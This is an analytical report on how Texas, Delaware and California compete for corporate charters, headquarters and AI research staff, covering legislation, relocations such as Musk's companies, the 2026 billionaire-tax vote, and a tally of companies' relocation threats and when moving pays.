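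According to Berger, Texas is less interested in incorporation fees and hopes that companies will also bring some of their operations. Senate Bill 1057, another 2025 Texas law, gives them a reason to do so by letting a company limit which shareholders can put proposals to a vote, but only if it has its headquarters in Texas or lists its shares on a Texas exchange. A company based in California could qualify by changing its charter and adding a Texas listing, without moving any staff.

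The first major test of SB 29 involved Southwest Airlines, a Texas company that had not moved from Delaware. After Southwest stopped letting passengers check bags for free, a shareholder named Gusinsky, who owned 100 shares, filed a derivative suit over the change. Southwest had adopted a bylaw requiring shareholders to own 3 percent of its stock to bring such a suit, and in 2026 a federal district court dismissed the case, *Gusinsky v. Reynolds*. The judge rejected Gusinsky's arguments that it was unfair to apply the requirement to someone who already owned shares and that it violated the Texas constitution's guarantee of open courts, A&O Shearman reported.

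The ruling helps companies that adopt the rule, but it came from a federal trial court, and the Texas Supreme Court could still read the state constitution differently. The facts also favoured Southwest, because baggage fees are an ordinary business decision that courts in any state would hesitate to second-guess. A judge might be less comfortable with the rule if it prevented anyone from challenging a chief executive who had diverted company assets to himself.

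Sautter and Baheti (2026) calculate in *Delaware and Texas Are Moving Toward India on Shareholder Rights* that 3 percent of Tesla's stock is worth about $42 billion. The median holding among American families that own stock directly is about $15,000, so it would take 2.8 million families with that holding to reach the 3 percent threshold. Tornetta held nine shares when he challenged Musk's pay.

Defenders of the rule point out that shareholders can combine their holdings. Sautter and Baheti reply that small investors can't easily find one another, because most hold shares through brokers and the company controls access to the shareholder list. Texas also lets a company refuse to show its records to shareholders who expect to sue. A derivative suit against Tesla's board would probably need the support of a very large investment firm, and such firms rarely bring them.

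### Does competition improve corporate law?

Law professors have argued about this competition since 1974, when William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published *Federalism and Corporate Law*. He described a "race for the bottom" led by Delaware. Managers choose where a company incorporates, and the state they choose earns money from it, so he expected legislators to write laws that please managers at shareholders' expense. He wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

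Ralph Winter answered in *State Law, Shareholder Protection, and the Theory of the Corporation* (1977) that if Delaware's law harmed shareholders, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Raising money would then cost those companies more, and a buyer could profit by taking one over and moving it to a state with better law. Managers would therefore have their own reasons to choose laws that investors like.

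Roberta Romano tested this in *Law as a Product* (1985) and found that share prices tended to rise around the time companies reincorporated, most of them in Delaware. She also argued that Delaware's dependence on franchise tax makes companies more willing to commit to it, because a state with so much to lose can be trusted to keep its law up to date. Price studies of this kind are hard to interpret because companies often reincorporate when they are planning an acquisition or some other change, and investors may be reacting to that.

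Robert Daines found in 2001 that companies incorporated in Delaware were worth more than similar companies incorporated elsewhere. Guhan Subramanian reported in 2004 that the difference had been limited to smaller companies in the early 1990s and had since disappeared. Michal Barzuza and David Smith found in 2014 that companies incorporated in Nevada were 30 to 40 percent more likely to publish accounts they later had to correct. Ofer Eldar argued in 2018 that Nevada's law could still benefit shareholders of some small companies, for which lawsuits are relatively expensive.

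Lucian Bebchuk took a narrower position than Cary in *Federalism and the Corporation* (1992). He thought competition worked well on questions where managers and shareholders want the same thing, such as efficient merger procedures. He expected it to fail where managers or controlling shareholders can gain at investors' expense, especially in deals with their own company. Bebchuk and Alma Cohen later found that states with laws against hostile takeovers, which protect managers' jobs, kept more of their local companies.

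The events of 2025 fit Bebchuk's argument well. SB 21 weakened the rules on deals with controlling shareholders and limited investors' access to the records they use to uncover bad deals. Delaware made these changes to keep companies whose controlling shareholders could move them without anyone else's support. CalPERS, California's public pension fund, opposed the bill, but it couldn't move Meta to a state with stricter rules. Winter's argument is strongest when a founder first sells shares to the public, because investors can then demand a lower price, and weaker when the founder decides to move after they own the shares.

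Some evidence also supports Winter's side. Delaware did not copy Texas's 3 percent rule, and most large companies have stayed. Townsend argued for SB 21 partly by saying that rival states offer shareholders fewer protections, according to WGMD's *Governor Meyer Signs Senate Bill 21 Strengthening Delaware’s Corporate Law*. Shareholders at Archer and Texas Capital Bancshares refused to approve moves to Texas. Investors bought SpaceX's shares despite its limits on lawsuits, though they may have wanted the shares enough to accept those limits.

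Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar argued in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law* (2002) that other states made no serious effort to compete with Delaware. That claim is now hard to defend, at least for Texas and Nevada. SB 21 may also have made it easier for other states to compete. Edward Rock, a corporate law scholar, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that other states can copy a written rule more easily than the judgement of experienced judges. If he is right, Delaware gave up some of its long-term advantage to deal with an immediate threat.

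Federal regulators are moving away from the national standards that Cary wanted. In September 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal the rule that requires companies to include certain shareholder proposals in the documents they send out before a vote. State law and each company's own rules would then govern such proposals. A law firm wrote on Mondaq that this could make Texas more attractive, because a qualifying company there can already refuse proposals from anyone who owns less than $1 million of stock or 3 percent of the voting shares, whichever is lower. Shareholders who meet that requirement must also seek support from holders of at least 67 percent of the voting power.

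## Why offices and research staff are harder to move

Texas Pacific Land became a Texas company 12 days after its shareholders voted. A developer with 2,000 researchers in San Francisco could not move them to Austin by shareholder vote. Each researcher would decide whether to go, and anyone who refused could probably find similar work nearby.

### Specialists and investors

California's lead is much larger in AI investment than in AI jobs generally. The state attracted at least three quarters of American venture capital in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, but had only about 15 percent of AI job postings in a 2024 study by Encina Advisors. Those postings probably include jobs at banks, hospitals and other ordinary employers. Research on the largest models is far more concentrated in the state, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all do a large part of theirs in the Bay Area.

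Economists have measured how much specialists gain from working near one another. *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021) used patents to follow 109,846 American inventors. The ten largest computer science clusters had 69 percent of the country's inventors in that field. Inventors who moved to a city with more people in their own field produced more and better patents.

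Route Fifty's *Why U.S. Tech Inventors Are So Highly Clustered* (2019) reports that a cluster that is 10 percent larger raises a top inventor's output by 0.66 percent a year. Some clusters are many times larger than others, so moving between them can have a much bigger effect. If the relationship holds across the whole range of sizes, an inventor who moves to a cluster a tenth of the size will produce roughly 15 percent fewer patents.

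Inventors might move to large clusters just as their careers are taking off, which would exaggerate the benefit. Moretti therefore also studied Rochester, New York, where Kodak's decline shrank the local cluster for reasons that had little to do with inventors at other employers. Those inventors became less productive. In an earlier version of the paper, he estimated that spreading inventors evenly across cities would cut the number of American patents by about 11 percent.

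This research is only a rough guide to AI laboratories. The patents date from 1971 to 2007, and AI developers keep much of their best work secret instead of patenting it. Moretti also measured what happens when one inventor moves. If a developer moved 2,000 researchers together, they would still have their colleagues and would lose only their proximity to researchers at other companies. The greater difficulty would be persuading all 2,000 to go, and then recruiting more people in a smaller city.

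Companies' own decisions are more direct evidence. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its June 2026 stock-market listing, says its AI division has its headquarters in Palo Alto "to attract and retain top AI research talent". The engineers who design and train Grok work there. A prospectus is partly a sales document, but SpaceX had little reason to flatter California, since its own headquarters is in Texas and its chief executive has often criticised the state.

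Google has recently been moving people to California. In August 2026, seven months after SB 53 took effect, The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* reported that the company was concentrating its AI leadership in Mountain View and that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its senior AI executives, had moved there.

Remote work weakens the case for clustering somewhat. *The Rise of Remote Work* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026) found that one in eight Californian employees works mainly from home, three times as many as in 2019, with an especially large increase in technology jobs. A developer could therefore move its headquarters to Austin and let its researchers keep working from Oakland. That would make the move cheaper, but California's income tax and employment laws would still apply to those researchers.

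### Non-compete agreements

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from joining a rival for some time after leaving a job. California has refused to enforce most of them since 1872. Since 2024, they have also been void under California law even if the employee signed in another state. Texas courts enforce them if the limits on time, place and type of work are reasonable.

California's ban on non-compete agreements makes it risky for a developer to announce a move. Suppose OpenAI told its San Francisco researchers to report to Austin in six months. Anthropic could start hiring those who wanted to stay that same week. OpenAI could offer bonuses, or rely on the shares that researchers lose if they quit early, but a rival that wanted them badly enough could match the bonuses and replace the shares. Trade secret law would limit what information they could take with them, but it wouldn't prevent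 them from changing jobs.

Once in Texas, the developer could ask new employees to sign non-competes. Non-competes would help it keep those employees but also give a researcher in California another reason to turn down the job.

Some evidence suggests that the rule affects how often people change jobs. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), by Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer, found that college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California. Rates were similarly high in the state's other computer clusters, which suggests that state law matters, not only the Valley's culture. Outside the computer industry, Californians did not change jobs more often than other Americans, so the law cannot be the whole explanation.

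California's geography also makes it harder for a company to keep its staff if it leaves the state. A company can move from Manhattan to New Jersey and keep most of its employees, because they can commute to the new office, but California's large cities are all far from the state line. *Business Relocation and Homegrown Jobs, 1992–2006*, an older study by the Public Policy Institute of California, concluded that very few California businesses could move to another state without replacing most of their workforce.

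### What Musk's companies moved

In recent years, no one has moved as many prominent headquarters out of California as Elon Musk, but much of each company's work stayed in the state.

| Company | Headquarters move | Reason Musk gave | What stayed in California or returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Palo Alto to Austin, announced in 2021 | Housing costs, and room to grow | More than 47,000 employees in early 2023; a new engineering headquarters in Palo Alto |
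| SpaceX | Hawthorne to Starbase, Texas, announced in 2024 | A state law on schools and gender identity | More than 6,000 employees; production of Falcon rockets and Dragon spacecraft |
| X | San Francisco to Austin, announced in 2024 | The same law | Staff from the San Francisco office, sent to San Jose and Palo Alto |

*Tesla to move headquarters to Texas* (Mashayekhi, 2021) reports that when Musk announced the move in October 2021, he said people found it hard to afford houses in California. He had also complained about the state's taxes and politics. Sixteen months later, he and Governor Newsom opened a global engineering headquarters for Tesla in Hewlett Packard's former head office in Palo Alto. The two men did not specify whether it would create any new jobs (Fortune, 2023). The title of the California Governor's Office's announcement, *Governor Newsom Welcomes New Tesla Global Engineering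 and AI HQ in California* (2023), also called it an AI headquarters.

Musk announced the SpaceX and X moves on the same day in July 2024. InnovationMap reported that he said "the final straw" was a new law barring school districts from requiring staff to tell parents when a child changes gender identity. SB 1047 was before the Legislature at the time, but Musk endorsed it less than six weeks later, so he was probably not leaving to escape it.

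SpaceX still builds its Falcon rockets, Dragon spacecraft and most of its engines in Hawthorne, and its prospectus mentions a continuing "corporate presence" there. *Inside the real estate supporting SpaceX's growth ambitions* (Boswell, Carlisle and colleagues, 2026) reports that the city lists the company as its largest employer, with more than 6,000 staff. That is roughly a quarter of SpaceX's worldwide workforce. In April 2026 the company paid $22 million for another six acres in Hawthorne. SpaceX had been developing its newer rocket, Starship, at Starbase in Texas for years before it moved its headquarters, so much of the new work was already going to Texas.

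X moved its San Francisco staff to other parts of the Bay Area. Fortune (2024) reported that three weeks after Musk's announcement, chief executive Linda Yaccarino emailed employees that the San Francisco office would close. The company sent them to San Jose and to Palo Alto, where they would share space with xAI. In September, Fortune (2024) found that X had no Texas headquarters yet and had not formally told anyone to move there.

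Since then xAI has grown in Palo Alto, where its offices cover almost 200,000 square feet, according to Boswell and colleagues. Musk chose not to put his AI researchers in Austin, where Tesla already had a headquarters.

### AI companies that did leave

Cognigy, a German company that makes AI agents for customer service, moved its American headquarters from San Francisco to Plano, near Dallas, in 2025. According to Dallas Innovates, its chief executive praised the area's "innovation, energy, and opportunity", and the company expected to hire faster there. 1190 Talk Radio's *AI Startup Ditches California for Pro-Business Texas* (2025) reported that Cognigy was taking its 50 employees along and hoped to grow to 100.

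Moving 50 people who sell and support software is much easier than moving a frontier laboratory. Cognigy builds agents for companies such as airlines and carmakers and does not train the largest models, so neither of California's frontier bills would have covered it. Its chief executive also did not mention AI regulation in his statement.

Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies, comes closer to having left a state over an AI law, though that state was Colorado. It moved its headquarters from Palo Alto to Denver in 2020, when its chief executive, Alex Karp, complained about Silicon Valley's values, according to Fox Business' *AI giant Palantir moves its headquarters to Florida*. In February 2026 it announced that it had moved again, to Miami. *Colorado Regulatory Climate Draws Scrutiny After Palantir Relocates Headquarters to Florida* (Vanessa Rutledge, 2026)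 attributes the second move to Colorado's law on high-risk AI systems, which Palantir discussed in its annual report.

That reading is possible, but the evidence for it is thin. Listed companies have to describe many kinds of legal risk in their annual reports, whether or not they plan to move. Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026) reported that Palantir announced the move in little more than a one-sentence post. The new headquarters was, at least at first, a shared office 17 miles north of central Miami. Colorado's law covered developers that did business in the state, so Palantir would have gained little from a new address if it kept its Colorado customers.

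### How many headquarters leave California

Bohn, Neumark and colleagues counted headquarters moves statewide for PPIC in *Are Company Headquarters Leaving California?* (2025). Between 2011 and 2021, California lost a net 1,250 headquarters, or 2.3 percent of the more than 53,000 it had at the start. About 83,200 jobs went with them, which was 3.6 percent of headquarters jobs but less than half a percent of the state's roughly 18 million nonfarm jobs. These are corrected figures from July 2026, and earlier news reports give lower ones.

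In 2011, about 240 headquarters left California and almost 230 arrived. By 2021, more than 400 were leaving and fewer than 200 arriving. Those that left tended to go to states with lower taxes and less regulation. In *California Technology Business Exits*, a Hoover Institution paper, Ohanian (2021) also blames taxes, regulation and housing policy for the departures. Both studies show that companies may respond to the general cost of doing business, but they offer no evidence about AI laws because they end before California had any frontier AI bill.

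Bohn and colleagues found that companies that moved their headquarters kept their other California branches and cut jobs there no faster than companies that stayed. New headquarters also mattered far more than departures. Entrepreneurs started 23,800 headquarters over the decade, and 16,500 closed.

Other researchers think the main loss is in hiring, which counting headquarters misses. The Bay Area Council Economic Institute's *Taking Stock of the Business Exodus* (2024) compared job postings before and after Tesla, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Charles Schwab and Snowflake moved their headquarters. All four kept hiring in California, but the state's share of new postings fell at three of them. It also fell at many companies that had stayed. Among the largest employers with headquarters in California, the share of openings inside the state fell from 33 percent before the pandemic to 25 percent.

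Fiscal Reality Check's *California's Anchor Firms Are Hiring. Just Not in California* extends this argument to 23 large listed employers, including Google, Meta and Nvidia. Between 2015 and 2026, their California workforce grew from about 301,000 to 390,000, but the state's share of their US workforce fell from 27.6 to 24.1 percent. At Tesla, the share fell from 57 to 44 percent. If each company had kept its 2015 share, California would have about 62,900 more jobs.

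The newsletter used these figures to argue against a tax on billionaires. Its comparison assumes that a company should keep the same share of its staff in California as it grows, which is doubtful for Amazon, whose warehouses have to be near customers all over the country. The steepest fall also came between 2019 and 2023, before Wiener introduced SB 1047. Housing costs and the spread of remote work are more likely causes than AI regulation.

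Still, the hiring figures support the more cautious warning about SB 1047, that developers would stay but do more of their hiring elsewhere. The figures do not show whether the newest laboratories are doing this, because Fiscal Reality Check left out OpenAI and Anthropic for lack of data. OpenAI's recent leases suggest that it expects to grow mostly in the Bay Area.

Losing a headquarters can have larger effects over several decades. In 1998 San Francisco lost Bank of America's headquarters to Charlotte, North Carolina, after a merger. The Bay Area Council Economic Institute found that San Francisco had 61,000 finance jobs that year and slightly fewer than 60,000 at the end of 2023. In Charlotte's county the number rose from about 44,000 to more than 100,000. The institute concedes that the merger was only one of several causes. If OpenAI moved its headquarters to Austin, the effect on California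 might be small for years, then grow large as other companies and investors followed.

### Computing sites

Developers already put their computers far from their researchers. Engineers in Palo Alto train Grok on machines roughly 1,800 miles away, in and around Memphis, Tennessee. OpenAI and Meta likewise use sites in Texas and Ohio.

According to SpaceX's prospectus, xAI built its first Memphis site, Colossus, in the shell of an old Electrolux appliance factory and had the first group of machines running in 122 days. At the second site, this took 91 days. SpaceX gives about two years as the industry norm for a 100-megawatt data centre on undeveloped land. The comparison overstates xAI's speed advantage, because its figures cover only the first machines at each site, but reusing a building clearly saved time.

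Together the two sites provide about one gigawatt, as much as a large nuclear reactor. xAI built its own gas-fired power plant to get that much electricity without waiting for the local grid. Boswell and colleagues report that xAI chose another site, just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, because it was next to an existing gas power station. The company also chose Memphis partly for its power and available land.

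Community groups sued xAI, claiming that it had run gas turbines without the permits it needed. A company in a hurry may prefer a state or county that approves power equipment quickly to one with no AI law.

Local governments also compete for large industrial projects with tax breaks. Officials in Grimes County, Texas, offered SpaceX ten years without property tax on a chip factory planned with Tesla and Intel, in exchange for a $10 million payment. SpaceX expected to invest at least $55 billion there. No state could offer comparable savings to a research office, because offices contain much less taxable equipment.

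SpaceX does not list AI regulation among its reasons for choosing sites. In its prospectus, it describes AI laws as a cost of developing and selling its products, and warns separately that environmental, health and safety rules for data centres may change. This makes sense, because training Grok in Tennessee does not exempt xAI from SB 53.

A developer in San Francisco can even start using machines in another state without building anything, by signing a contract for computing power. SpaceX, for example, has agreed to sell computing power to Anthropic and Google. New data centres in Texas or Tennessee are therefore very weak evidence that a developer is leaving California.

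### The proposed tax on billionaires

In 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, which gave some of the people behind these companies a far stronger reason to leave than SB 53 had. A healthcare workers' union, SEIU-UHW, proposed a one-time tax of 5 percent on the wealth of anyone worth more than $1 billion. Ynetnews' *The ‘Avengers’ won* explains that the tax would have applied to people who were California residents on 1 January 2026, and that their shares in private companies would have counted as wealth. The union expected the tax to raise $100 billion over five years, and the Hoover Institution's *CA Decides* reports that 90 percent of the money was reserved for healthcare.

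The residency date was meant to stop billionaires from avoiding the tax by leaving after the union qualified it for the ballot, but it also gave anyone who heard about the proposal in late 2025 a deadline for moving. The California Budget & Policy Center warned that opponents would probably challenge the date in court.

Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, moved his residence to Nevada before the deadline. Ynetnews estimates his fortune at $260 billion, so the tax would have cost him about $13 billion. Google's other founder, Larry Page, also left the state and moved several of his companies on paper, including Dynatomics, a three-year-old AI company. The Real Deal's *Larry Page plots Texas HQ for AI startup* (2026) reports that on 30 December 2025 Page filed documents giving the company an address in Keller, Texas. At about the same time, Dynatomics leased 73,000 square feet of research space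 in Palo Alto.

Dolan and Iyer reported in *California voters reject one-time wealth tax on billionaires* that other technology leaders had talked of moving their homes, and even their businesses, if the measure passed. Mark Zuckerberg has lived in Miami since February 2026, according to Fiscal Reality Check, but Meta's headquarters stayed in Menlo Park. If he was still a California resident on 1 January, he moved too late to avoid this tax, though he might have wanted to avoid later ones.

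The two sides disagreed about how much money was at stake. According to a Stanford University study cited by CBS News, Brin, Page, the investor Peter Thiel and others who had already left had taken about $540 billion with them, or 30 percent of the wealth the state could have taxed. The study put the likely revenue at only about $30 billion, which is $70 billion less than the union's estimate. A 5 percent tax on the wealth that left would have raised $27 billion, so the rest of the gap must come from other assumptions. The study may also count too many departures as caused by the tax, since Fiscal Reality Check dates Thiel's move to March 2024, long before the union proposed the tax.

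Opponents also argued that California would lose money in the long run, because it would collect the new tax once but lose the departed billionaires' income tax every year. Joshua Rauh and three co-authors estimated a net loss of $24.7 billion, which Fiscal Reality Check used in its case against the measure. Supporters, including the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz, pointed out that California had attracted more venture funding since the union introduced the measure. The increase is good evidence that investors had not deserted the state's companies, but we can infer little from it about where the investors would live.

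On 3 November 2026 voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8 to 47.2 percent, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026). Opponents gave $378.4 million to defeat it, including $102 million from Brin, while the supporters' campaign raised $33.5 million. Newsom also opposed it, arguing that it would drive wealthy residents away. According to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, voters narrowly approved a competing measure, Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets. The union plans to try again in 2028, but it would first have to persuade voters to undo that ban.

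Brin could leave California without persuading any engineers to come along or giving up his Google shares. He only had to live somewhere else and be able to prove it to California's tax authority. A developer that moved its laboratory to escape SB 53's small fines would risk losing hundreds of researchers to rivals, and the law would probably still apply to it.

Fiscal Reality Check argues that headquarters tend to follow founders within one to three years, citing Tesla, Oracle and Palantir. Three companies are too few to establish a rule, and Palantir left California years before Thiel did. Google would be a better test, since both of its founders left in late 2025. If the pattern held, its headquarters would move by the end of 2028, but in the first eight months after the founders left, Google brought more of its AI leadership to Mountain View.

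## Counting the threats and judging which were credible

A case counts here as a threat if someone named a company, a kind of move and a state action that would trigger it. The state action can be a law, a court ruling or an attorney general's decision. The cases run from January 2024 to early December 2026. They include moves that companies announced only after the state had acted, although those companies spoke more to report a decision than to make a threat.

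Most of the companies that left Delaware don't qualify, because their boards usually cited the state's legal environment or taxes in general rather than a particular ruling or law. Changes of legal home and changes of headquarters have separate totals because politicians often welcome a new charter as if the company had moved to their state. When Dell's board recommended a Texas charter, Texas Governor Greg Abbott predicted that "more businesses are sure to follow" (Texas Tribune, 2026), although Dell's headquarters had been in Texas for decades.

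### Eight cases

| Company | Date | Speaker | Kind of move | Trigger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | February 2024 | Elon Musk | Legal home, Delaware to Texas | Delaware ruling on Musk's Tesla pay | Carried out |
| Tesla | April 2024 | Musk and Tesla's board | Legal home, Delaware to Texas | The same ruling | Carried out |
| SpaceX | July 2024 | Musk | Headquarters, California to Texas | California law on schools and gender identity | Carried out |
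| X | July 2024 | Musk | Headquarters, California to Texas | The same law | Partly carried out |
| Meta | January 2025 | Unnamed people, in the press | Legal home, out of Delaware | Delaware court rulings (inferred) | Untested: the state gave way |
| Walmart | Early 2025 | Corporate lawyers | Legal home, out of Delaware | Delaware court rulings (inferred) | Untested: the state gave way |
| Andreessen Horowitz | July 2025 | The firm | Legal home, Delaware to Nevada | Delaware Court of Chancery decisions | Carried out |
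| OpenAI | September 2025 | Unnamed people, in the press | Probably headquarters, out of California | California's attorney general opposing its restructuring | Untested: he did not oppose it |

Classifying some of these outcomes required judgement. The Los Angeles Times' *Public Storage is the latest company to leave California for Texas* (2026) lists both SpaceX and X among the companies whose headquarters Musk moved in 2024. X sent its San Francisco staff to other Bay Area offices, though, so its move was only partial. SpaceX also kept thousands of employees in California, but it did get the new headquarters Musk had announced.

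Meta never publicly explained its reported interest in leaving Delaware. Reuters reported in *Meta in talks to reincorporate in Texas or another state, exit Delaware* (2025) that Meta had talked to Texas officials about moving its legal home, and that the company declined to comment on those plans. Delaware's leaders assumed that the courts were the problem and changed the law. In 2026 the law firm Husch Blackwell still described Meta only as reportedly considering a move. OpenAI's case counts as a headquarters move because its agreement with California dealt with its headquarters, though the original press report did not specify what would move.

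| Outcome | Legal home | Headquarters | Triggered by an AI rule | Other trigger | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried out | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Partly carried out | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Not carried out although the state acted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Untested | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Denied | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Companies carried out five of the eight moves at least in part, but this does not mean that most threats are real, because in all five cases the company announced the move after the state had acted. The other three companies, Meta, Walmart and OpenAI, were reportedly considering a move while officials could still change course, and in each case the officials did what the company wanted or chose not to oppose it. The table therefore contains no case in which a company threatened to leave, the state went ahead anyway, and the company had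 to decide whether to leave.

Musk came closest to making such a threat. When he announced the SpaceX and X moves, he wrote that he had told Newsom about a year earlier that laws like the one on schools would force "families and companies to leave California", according to TRT World's *Elon Musk ditches California for Texas with SpaceX, X HQ shift*. By his account, though, he was talking about families and companies in general, not threatening to move SpaceX or X. Musk also made four of the five moves that went ahead, so the totals partly reflect his own willingness to move companies.

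### Warnings about other companies

| Speaker | Date | Who would leave | Trigger | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, by his own later account | Mid-2023 | Families and companies | Laws like the one on schools and gender identity | Passed the law |
| Chamber of Progress | Mid-2024 | Technology companies | SB 1047 | Removed the perjury clause, then vetoed the bill |
| Andreessen Horowitz | August 2024 | AI developers | SB 1047 | Vetoed the bill |
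| Representative Lofgren | August 2024 | Companies | SB 1047 | Vetoed the bill |
| Encina Advisors | August 2024 | Much of the AI industry | SB 1047 | Vetoed the bill |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | Engineers and entrepreneurs | SB 1047 | Vetoed the bill |
| OpenAI | August 2025 | Startups | A burdensome liability regime | Signed SB 53, which has no such regime for startups |
| CCIA, a trade association | December 2026 | Some online services | Inconsistent state AI rules | Not a single decision |

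Seven of these eight warnings concern AI rules, but none of the eight threats does. Opponents of the California bills repeatedly predicted that developers would leave, but no developer publicly said it would. Some may have said so in private, as Dario Amodei seemed to suggest in 2024 when he dismissed talk of relocation as a negotiating tactic.

A trade association risks very little by predicting that other companies will leave. A company that says it may leave has to reassure its employees and landlord, and officials may remember the threat if it stays. A company's own threat is therefore better evidence that companies will leave than a trade association's warning, though both can turn out to be empty.

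### Reclassifying the doubtful cases

Walmart is the easiest case to remove, because the claim came from lawyers, not the company. Without it there would be seven cases, two of them untested. OpenAI could be reclassified from "untested" to "denied", because Bisnow, a property news site, reported that it had denied considering a departure, but OpenAI said only that it had no plans to leave. If SpaceX's headquarters move counted as partial because so many employees stayed, the totals would be three moves carried out and two partly carried out.

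A stricter reading of the rule would exclude Meta, Walmart and OpenAI. Meta did not name a trigger, Walmart did not speak for itself, and nobody specified what OpenAI would move. That would leave only the five moves announced after the state had acted, four of them by Musk's companies.

Looser criteria would add Palantir, which moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami in 2026, and would raise the total to nine and the number carried out to five. It would be the only case triggered by an AI rule, but Palantir is not a frontier developer and did not blame Colorado's AI law when it announced the move. Larry Page's company Dynatomics would be a tenth case, partly carried out, if he gave it a new Texas address in response to the proposed wealth tax.

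Adding all 33 public companies that Analysis Group counted as leaving Delaware would raise the number of completed legal-home moves from three to 35, since Tesla is already in the table. It would add no headquarters moves and no moves over AI rules. None of these changes would add a frontier developer that left California over a frontier AI law.

### When leaving pays

A threat is credible if the company would still want to leave after the state ignored the threat. If a law costs the company C, moving would remove a share a of that cost, and the move itself costs M, then leaving pays when a × C is greater than M, with all costs measured over the same period.

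The examples below cover five years. They use the actual $250,000 annual cap on Delaware's franchise tax and $1 million maximum fine under SB 53. Figures marked as assumed are illustrative.

| | Moving a legal home out of Delaware | Moving a headquarters and research staff to escape SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| C | $11.25 million: $1.25 million in franchise tax, plus lawsuits at $2 million a year (assumed) | $55 million: compliance at $10 million a year (assumed), plus one maximum fine a year (assumed) |
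| a | 0.8 (assumed) | 0.05 (assumed) |
| a × C | $9 million | $2.75 million |
| M | $3 million (assumed) | $600 million (assumed) |
| Does leaving pay? | Yes | No |

In the Delaware example, *a* is high because the company stops paying nearly all the franchise tax and future disputes come under another state's law. It is below 1 because shareholders can sue in any state, and Delaware law still governs claims from before the move. The tax saving alone would not cover the $3 million cost within five years.

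The shareholder vote can change whether a move is worth proposing, because a company that loses the vote still owes most of the costs, as Archer Aviation warned. If the company in the example had only a 30 percent chance of winning, its expected saving would be $2.7 million, less than the cost of trying. A founder with most of the votes doesn't face that risk. He may also propose a move that barely saves the company money, because the company bears the cost while he gets much of the protection from lawsuits.

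The $600 million moving cost in the California example assumes that 600 of 2,000 researchers refuse to move and that replacing each one costs $1 million. Moving would avoid little of the law's cost (a is near zero) because the law would probably still apply as long as the company served Californians. Senator Wiener made this point in response to the warnings about SB 1047. No court has decided whether it holds for SB 53, but even if moving removed the law's whole cost, the company would spend $600 million to save $55 million.

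Moving only the chief executive and a few colleagues would cost much less, perhaps $5 million, but it still wouldn't pay because the company would have the same duties under SB 53. Withdrawing from California altogether would raise *a* to nearly 1, but a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue and 12 percent of its sales in the state (both assumed) would give up $4.8 billion in revenue a year.

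SB 1047 was harder to judge because C could have been much larger. Suppose it delayed an important model and cost a developer $3 billion over five years, while moving still cost $600 million. Leaving would then save money if it removed more than a fifth of the bill's cost. Andreessen Horowitz argued that companies could avoid the bill by moving, which would put the value of a near 1, while Wiener's answer implied that it was near zero. A threat to leave over SB 1047 could have been credible if the firm was right about the law, though Wiener probably had the better argument.

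OpenAI also had a lot at stake in its dispute with California's attorney general, because $19 billion of funding depended on the restructuring. Assuming that losing the funding would have cost OpenAI a tenth of that sum, or $1.9 billion, and that moving would have cost $600 million, leaving would have saved money if it avoided more than about a third of the loss. It probably would have avoided less, since Delaware's attorney general could also have sued. Still, OpenAI's reported threat was easier to believe than a threat to leave over SB 53 would have been.

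How much regulation a company escapes by leaving California also depends on where it goes. Los Angeles Times' *As companies move out of state, is California's $4.25 trillion economy really* (2026) describes a Public Policy Institute of California study that counted words such as "shall" and "prohibited" in business regulations. The average California business was subject to about 3,700 such constraints, the most in the country. Texas ranked fourth, with about 2,900, so a move there would remove only about a fifth of them. Counting words is a crude way to measure regulation, because one prohibition can burden a business more than a hundred reporting rules. Still, a company moving from California to Texas should not expect to escape regulation.

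### Leaving or complaining

A company that dislikes a law can leave, or it can stay and try to change the law. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses "exit" and "voice" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that complaints carry more weight when the person making them could leave, but that people who can leave easily may not bother to complain.

Lobbying is the better choice for the developer in the SB 53 example. If it spends $10 million on a campaign with a 30 percent chance of getting the law overridden (both figures are assumed), the expected saving is $16.5 million, which is more than the campaign costs. Relocating would lose it nearly $600 million. Lobbying is even more attractive if other developers share the cost. This helps explain why developers put so much money into federal preemption and elections but did not publicly threaten to move over SB 53.

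Companies unhappy with Delaware can both complain and leave. Meta's reported interest in leaving made legislators listen to its complaints, and its founder controlled enough votes to approve a move. Small investors who disliked Delaware's new law had far less bargaining power because they could only sell their shares.

### How often companies mean it

Companies asking for tax breaks also tell governments that they might go elsewhere. The government can't know what a company would do without the tax break, and the company has a reason to exaggerate. Economists have tried to estimate how often tax breaks change a company's decision.

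Bartik (2018), in *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development*, reviewed 34 estimates from 30 studies. He concluded that typical incentives probably decide the location for 2 to 25 percent of the companies that receive them, and that the rest would have made a similar decision anyway. He also thought many of the studies overestimated how often incentives mattered.

*Exit Options in Firm-Government Negotiations* (Jensen 2017) examined Chapter 313, a Texas tax-break programme. The programme was useful to study because the companies negotiated under almost identical conditions and differed mainly in their ability to walk away. Only 15 percent of the participating companies would have invested in another state without the tax break, according to the abstract quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*.

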